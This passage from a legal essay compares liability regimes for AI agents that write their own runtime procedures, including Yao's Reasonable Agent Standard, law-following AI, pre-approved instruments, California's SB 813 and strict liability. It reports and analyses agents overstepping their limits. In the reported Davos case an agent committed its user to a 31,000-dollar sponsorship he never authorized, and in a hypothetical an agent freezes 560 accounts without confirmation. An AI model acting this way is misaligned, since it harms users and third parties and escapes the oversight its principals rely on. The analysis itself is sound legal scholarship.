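SR 26-2 isn't a safe harbor, even for ordinary models. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They also don't promise immunity to a bank that follows every suggestion. A bank whose agent misses suspicious transactions still has to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, whether or not the guidance covers the agent. Other regulators have applied existing rules to agents, as FDA did in its letter to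 Purolea.

The exclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because an agent can produce something that the guidance does cover. Consider three tasks that a bank might give the same agent:

- The agent writes a statistical formula that scores borrowers, and the bank uses the formula for a year. The guidance excludes the agent, but the formula looks like an ordinary quantitative model, so the bank should validate it as one.
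- The agent writes a fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above $9,000. The guidance doesn't treat simple rules as models, whoever writes them.
- The agent writes a runtime procedure for investigating one customer. The guidance excludes this use of agentic AI, so the bank has to choose its own controls.

For the third task, the bank can borrow some of the guidance's principles. One is to validate a model before using it, or to limit or closely monitor its use if an urgent need prevents validation. A bank can't validate a procedure that doesn't exist until the investigation begins, but it can test the agent on past cases and restrict the steps it may choose. Another principle is "effective challenge," which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. A second copy of the agent can't provide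 effective challenge because it lacks both the independence and the influence.

However, existing methods for managing model risk may not suit a bank's agents. FinCEN has said that guidance on model risk may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to systems for detecting financial crime, and plans to work with the banking regulators on the problem. Until they resolve it, a bank that lets an agent rewrite its monitoring rules should keep a dated record of its choice of controls, as it would to prepare for a negligence claim. Proposed safe harbors for AI developers don't change this, because a bank can't rely on a protection that isn't yet law.

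## Proposals to change the duty of care

Safe harbors protect companies from some claims, but they don't settle how careful a company must be when no safe harbor applies. Scholars and legislators have proposed new rules for AI agents. Some proposals would judge the agent's design, or have a responsible person set binding limits before the agent acts. Others would reward companies that submit to outside audits, or make companies pay for harm even if they were careful. California has enacted an audit law, but the scholarly proposals have no legal force. Most of these ideas would give a procedure the agent writes at runtime less weight than the company deploying it might hope.

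### Standards for the agent's design

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers of agents. The standard draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Two people who paint a house together plan around each other's part, adjust to what the other does, and know that they share a plan. An agent can imitate this well enough that its user stops checking, even while it does something the user never planned.

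One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorized the goal but had never planned to buy a sponsorship.

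Yao's standard has four requirements:

1. Confirmation: before a high-risk act, the agent describes what it is about to do and gets explicit approval. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
2. Transparency: the agent shows its sources and its uncertainty when somebody may rely on its advice for an important decision.
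3. Grounding: during a long task, the agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by asking the user to renew its permissions.
4. Logging: whoever controls the recording keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

A claimant would have to prove that the agent lacked one of these features and that the gap caused the harm. Yao argues that courts can check this more easily than they can judge whether an AI system's output was reasonable, because the features are visible in the code, the interface and the logs. But the defendant company usually controls those records, so Yao would let a court treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. For example, a retailer whose agent discards each plan after a minute could have to prove that the agent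 was safe. In negligence cases now, a gap in the records usually hurts the claimant first.

The standard allows runtime procedures, but mainly as evidence of who should pay. Yao would have a court look at the harmful step and answer four questions from the log:

- Did a person give the agent a goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
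- Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation?

If the chain exists, the agent chose a bad way to reach an authorized goal, as in Davos. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Since nobody can sue the agent, liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that gave it such broad powers. If there is no chain, the agent pursued an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job to run a personal errand, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The company gains nothing in either case by proving that the agent followed its own plan.

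Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they edit files, run commands or use the network. These approval steps address technical risks, which only partly overlap with legal ones. For example, a request to a weather service and a request that pays a supplier both use the network, but only the payment commits the company to anything.

The standard's obvious weakness is alert fatigue. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests, and that nobody has tested the standard against real court decisions or users' behavior. A developer could also add a "Proceed?" box and claim to have met the first requirement, which is the kind of cosmetic compliance Krawiec objects to.

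Yao would reserve confirmation for high-risk acts and require a description of each one. A user who gives informed and specific permission for the agent to act alone would take on more of the blame, but a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" would not cover false accusations against a third party. This limit on confirmation helps a personal assistant that books a few trips a month much more than it helps a retailer, because almost everything a retailer's agent does affects a customer. Unless courts read "affects third parties" narrowly, the retailer would need approval for nearly every procedure, and its reviewers would soon approve them without reading them.

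### Legal duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, go further and argue that the law should place duties on agents directly. They would make an agent a "legal actor", which can act and owe duties in law but need not be a legal person, because it need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for small children, who have many rights and few duties. They concede that nobody should blame a knife for a stabbing, but they think that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

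An agent has no money to pay damages, so the proposal would work mainly by placing duties on people and companies. They would have to make sure that an agent refuses to break the law, even when the person it works for orders it to. O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to enforce this without settling on one. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, make deployers strictly liable for agents that don't, or punish people who knowingly use such agents. In one of the milder versions, using an agent that isn't designed to follow the law would itself count as a breach of the duty of care, and the user would be liable for any resulting injury.

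The claimant would then have to prove how the agent tends to behave. One unlawful act would not be enough, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect even a law-following agent to break the law occasionally. The best evidence would come from testing. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a test could easily separate the best models from the worst, but the proposal does not specify how reliable an agent must be or which laws it must follow.

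A runtime procedure would become part of the agent's conduct, which a court could compare with the law as it would an employee's. The procedure could also help prove intent. Critics object that software has no intentions, so it can't violate a law that requires intent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, and that courts already infer people's intentions from outward signs. Under their approach, if the wheelchair seller's agent had written "add a custom seat, although the doctor did not order one" in its procedure, that would be strong evidence of intent. The same line would be weaker evidence if it appeared only in the agent's stated reasoning, which often leaves out what led to the decision.

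It is harder to say what an agent should do when the law is unclear. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach a conclusion that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, but many legal questions never reach a court. Even a sensible prediction might not protect the agent's deployer, because under *Jerman* a debt collector is not excused for an honest misreading of the FDCPA.

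The authors are most confident about regulating government AI agents in advance, because official immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent there. They would require such agents to pass an evaluation before deployment in some high-stakes roles. They are unsure how far to regulate private companies in advance, and worry that an approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty. A lighter option is to make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them. Ordinary deployers could use these disclosures to compare agents before buying one.

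### Meeting the duty before the agent acts

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) argues that the law increasingly expects people to use capable automated tools while still holding those people responsible for the results. Safety law, for example, often requires whatever precautions are reasonably practicable, so a cheap and effective new tool can become compulsory. But a person supervising an AI agent can't watch thousands of decisions a minute, so the paper proposes that supervisors exercise their judgment earlier.

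Their system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would work as follows:

1. A company registers the agent with an independent registry, which links it to a person or organization that is legally responsible for it.
2. The responsible person approves binding instruments that state what the agent may do. These are legal documents that software can also read, with terms such as a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers.
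3. Before each act that the instruments cover, a separate piece of software checks it against them. It allows the act, denies it, escalates it to the responsible person, or forwards it to a central system that has the information needed to decide.
4. If the software escalates an act, the person sees exactly what the agent proposes. If the person approves, the software carries out that act and no other.
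5. The software records each decision.

On this view, the registered person discharges the duty partly through the instruments and partly by deciding escalated cases. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair to treat the trades as the investor's own, even though the investor doesn't approve each one. For regulated professions, they suggest amending the law to recognize registered AI systems, tie each one to a registered professional, and extend the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to the system's work.

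A Singapore case, *Quoine v. B2C2*, gives the idea some support. A pricing error led a trading platform to execute an algorithm's cryptocurrency orders at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake the other side should have known about. The majority looked at what the algorithm's programmer had known, from the time of programming until the contracts were formed, and held the parties to the trades. But that algorithm followed fixed rules. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a programmer's state of mind to software becomes less convincing as the software departs from what anybody had in mind. The case therefore applies much better to a fixed spending limit than to a plan that an agent writes for itself.

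A runtime procedure would have almost no legal weight of its own in this system. The agent could plan freely within the limits, and the company would base its defense on the instruments, much as a deployer today can rely on an approved template. The main additions are the registry, the legal form of the instruments, and software that checks each covered act against them.

The proposal doesn't change who has to prove carelessness, and its claim that the person "discharges" the duty is too strong as applied to outsiders. In a footnote, the authors concede that a defendant's own instrument can't determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The Indiana court reasoned similarly in *Wal-Mart v. Wright*, where the store's manual could not set the legal standard. The authors also acknowledge that a contract between companies divides the risk between them and may not help an injured stranger.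 The records would still help a court by showing what limits the responsible person chose and what that person approved.

The proposal depends on how well people write the limits. Blycha and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt about an agent that runs a profitable online business through dubious practices. The agent could stay within its spending limit, deal only with approved suppliers, and still mislead customers about prices. To catch this, the authors would add standards in ordinary language, such as a ban on misleading customers, and have a person or an AI model judge the agent's acts against them. They would also automatically narrow the agent's powers if its behavior departs from the expected pattern.

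Extra checks help little if they all miss the same errors. The authors therefore recommend using different models and mechanisms for the checks, and never letting a component that learns from past decisions widen an agent's authority.

The authors also acknowledge that people may approve requests carelessly. The system can respond to a flood of escalations by restricting the agent or requiring a second approver. But if someone approves a request without thinking, the system records their name and lets the act proceed, which makes blame easier to assign but does not prevent the harm. The authors are still running simulations to measure how much harm the system would prevent, and no existing digital identity scheme verifies AI agents. A company could adopt the central idea now, without a registry, by having a named manager approve limits that software enforces.

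### Outside audits and legal protection

Another way to judge a company's procedures is to have an independent expert examine them before anything goes wrong. Legislators can encourage this by giving audited companies an advantage in court. California considered three versions of that advantage in a single bill, SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes:

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | What it would mean for a claimant |
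|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Certification is an affirmative defense to liability | The claim fails if the defendant proves that the AI system had a certificate at the time of the injury |
| Revised draft | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | The claimant has to disprove it |
| Enacted law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | The claimant has the usual burden, and the court weighs the audit with the other evidence |

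Both drafts concerned claims for personal injury or property damage, and the presumption protected only developers. The enacted law offers much less protection but applies more widely. It covers lawsuits over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, so an ordinary deployer can also offer an audit as evidence. This is close to existing negligence law, where following a regulation or an industry custom helps a defendant but doesn't decide the case.

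SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Audits are voluntary, and a company isn't liable solely because it failed to meet one of the law's standards. It is too early for companies to plan a defense around the law because the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop the rules for choosing independent verification organizations, the auditors that the state will recognize as experts in AI risk.

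Once the rules exist, audits will work better for management systems than for individual procedures written at runtime. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor could examine how a collection agency approves templates and samples its agent's plans. But an audit in March cannot cover a plan that the agent will write in June, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

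The wording could also allow a claimant to use the audit. The relevant fact is that the company was audited to a recognized standard, and the law has no requirement that it passed. If the auditor warned that the agent could text people without checking their dates of birth, and the agency did nothing, the report would be some of the best evidence against the agency.

The main worry about letting companies pay for legal protection is that they will look for the most lenient auditor. An automatic defense would make this especially tempting, because a certificate from a poor audit could defeat a valid claim. According to CalMatters' copy of the law, an auditor that wants state recognition may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result, and it must be independent of the company's management. These rules don't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again.

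Supporters of stronger protection can reply that a company has little reason to pay for a voluntary audit if it still faces the same lawsuit. Arlen and Kraakman's argument about incentives partly supports them, since companies are more willing to look for problems when they benefit from doing so. But California's final version is the easiest to justify for agents that write runtime procedures, because a court can ask what the auditor examined and what changed afterwards.

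### Liability without carelessness

The most direct way to reduce the importance of procedure is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its agent causes even if it was not careless. According to Yao, the legal scholar David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable way to allocate losses from highly autonomous machines. The case for it is strongest where reasonable care still leaves a substantial risk.

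In the property manager example, the automatic check for dangerous heating shutoffs cost 10 cents per repair plan, and each plan still caused an average of $4 in damage to neighbors. Suppose the agent also saves the company $3 in labor per plan, and the employees it replaced caused almost no damage. If a court accepts the automatic check as reasonable care, the company gains $2.90 per plan while its neighbors lose $4. Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage and loses $1.10 per plan, so it would have to make the agent safer or stop using it for this work.

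Under strict liability, the company would still want good procedures, because fewer accidents would mean fewer payments. The rule would change who pays for the remaining accidents, but it wouldn't make the company add human review of every plan, because the automatic check is still the cheapest option on the same figures.

Strict liability also removes an incentive to supervise AI agents less, which Blycha and colleagues take from Kolt's work. Under agency law, a company's liability for a worker can depend on how much control it has over that person. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a company with less control over its agent might face less liability.

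Proposals differ on how much of the fault inquiry to abandon. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Rhode Island bill, H 5224, introduced in 2025, that would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for certain harms to third parties. The developer would be liable if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. The developer couldn't avoid liability by proving that it tested the model carefully. But a court would still have to decide whether a careful person would have done what the model did, so a procedure the model wrote at runtime would be important evidence for both sides. If the procedure was sensible and the harm was bad luck, the victim would still bear the loss.

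The Rhode Island bill targets developers, so it wouldn't directly affect a shop that uses somebody else's model, but other proposals would. One option that O'Keefe and colleagues list would make deployers strictly liable for agents that aren't law-following. Some scholars would go further and treat an agent like an employee, whose employer usually has to pay for wrongs committed on the job.

Opponents fear that strict liability would keep useful agents off the market. Yao warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or drive developers to places with more lenient laws. Blycha and colleagues think companies would avoid agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Supporters usually reply that insurance can turn an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability policies, and suggests lower premiums for companies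 whose agents meet the Reasonable Agent Standard. A company's procedures would then save it money even though they would not serve as a defense. Insurance works only if insurers can estimate the risk, which is difficult for agents whose behavior changes with each new model.

Strict liability can also discourage a company from looking for its own errors, as Arlen and Kraakman argued. A legislature could respond by requiring full compensation for victims while reducing fines for companies that find and report their own errors. This would weaken the incentive not to look but wouldn't remove it, because the company would still have to pay compensation. Strict liability also doesn't help a victim if the responsible company can't pay, so some scholars want compulsory insurance or a compensation fund as well.

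### Five hundred frozen accounts

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent also lets customers keep store credit in online accounts. One Friday evening, the agent notices a jump in refunds. It writes a fraud check that freezes every account with three or more refunds in 30 days, and follows it exactly. The check freezes 560 accounts, of which 60 belong to a fraud ring and 500 to innocent customers, mostly landlords and small offices that had each returned several heaters that the retailer had recalled. The innocent customers can't use their credit for six days, and each loses about $30 by buying replacements elsewhere, or $15,000 in total. The retailer's approved template covers refunds but not account freezes.

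Existing law may not help these customers much. They can demand their credit back under their contracts with the retailer, but a negligence claim for the $15,000 is difficult because American law recognizes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident. The European Union's new product liability rules don't cover such losses either.

Yao's standard would make the retailer's position worse in one respect. The agent should have asked for confirmation before freezing the accounts, because the freeze affected hundreds of people and their money. According to the log, the agent froze them to reduce refund fraud, a goal the retailer had set, so this was a bad way to pursue an authorized aim. The developer could be at fault for leaving out the confirmation step, and the retailer for letting the agent freeze any number of accounts. A request that said only "Freeze 560 suspicious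 accounts?" would probably have been approved, but mentioning the recall might have stopped the mistake. The standard defines only careful design, so the customers would still need a court to accept that the retailer or developer owed them a duty to prevent financial loss.

If agents were legally required to obey the law, the first question would be whether the freeze was illegal. The proposal would not help the customers if the agent wrote a bad fraud check without breaking any law. If the freeze broke a consumer-protection law, however, they might gain a claim they lack today, because O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending negligence liability to purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully. The retailer would respond with test results showing that its agent normally refuses to break the law.

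Under the proposal by Blycha and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether anyone thought about freezes beforehand. Suppose the head of customer service had approved a limit of 20 freezes a day, with any others needing a person's decision. The software would have frozen 20 accounts, about 18 of which probably belonged to innocent customers, and escalated the other 540. A manager who opened a few of those would have seen the recalled heaters. If the instruments, like the retailer's template, didn't mention freezes, the software might have let all 560 freezes through. The retailer could prove that its agent stayed within its limits, but the customers could reply that the limits were careless.

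An audit under SB 813 would be one piece of evidence among many, assuming recognized standards existed by then. The bill's earlier drafts probably would not have applied, because frozen credit is not a personal injury or, in the ordinary sense, property damage. The audit report would help the retailer if the auditor had approved its controls on account freezes, but would help very little if the auditor had looked only at refunds.

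Strict liability for deployers would give the customers the simplest case, if the law covered financial losses. They would have to prove that the agent froze their accounts and what it cost them. The retailer's template, log and tests would not be a defense. Under a rule like Rhode Island's, the customers would instead sue the model's developer and argue that a careful employee would have checked for recalls before treating three refunds as fraud.

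| Approach | Whom it mainly reaches | What the customers would have to prove | Use of the agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable Agent Standard | Developers, and deployers that give agents broad powers | A missing safeguard, unless missing logs shift the burden | Helps to decide who is at fault |
| Law-following AI | Developers, deployers or users, depending on the version | That the agent wasn't designed to follow the law | Evidence of an unlawful act or intent |
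| Instruments set beforehand | Any deployer with a registered agent | Carelessness, as now | Little, since the limits matter more |
| California's SB 813 | Developers and deployers that choose an audit | Carelessness, as now | Little, since the audit covers controls |
| Strict liability | Developers in the Rhode Island bill, deployers in other versions | Harm, its cause and, in Rhode Island, conduct that would be wrongful in a person | None as a defense, except to show that the agent acted reasonably under the Rhode Island bill |

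The cost of proof may matter as much as the legal test. No customer will hire an expert to examine an agent's design over a $30 loss, and the expert could easily cost more than the $15,000 that all 500 customers lost together. In a case like this, a regulator or a much larger group of claimants would therefore have to enforce any approach that depends on proving faulty design or carelessness. Strict liability would make small claims cheaper to bring, but a retailer with excellent controls would owe the same $15,000 as one with none.
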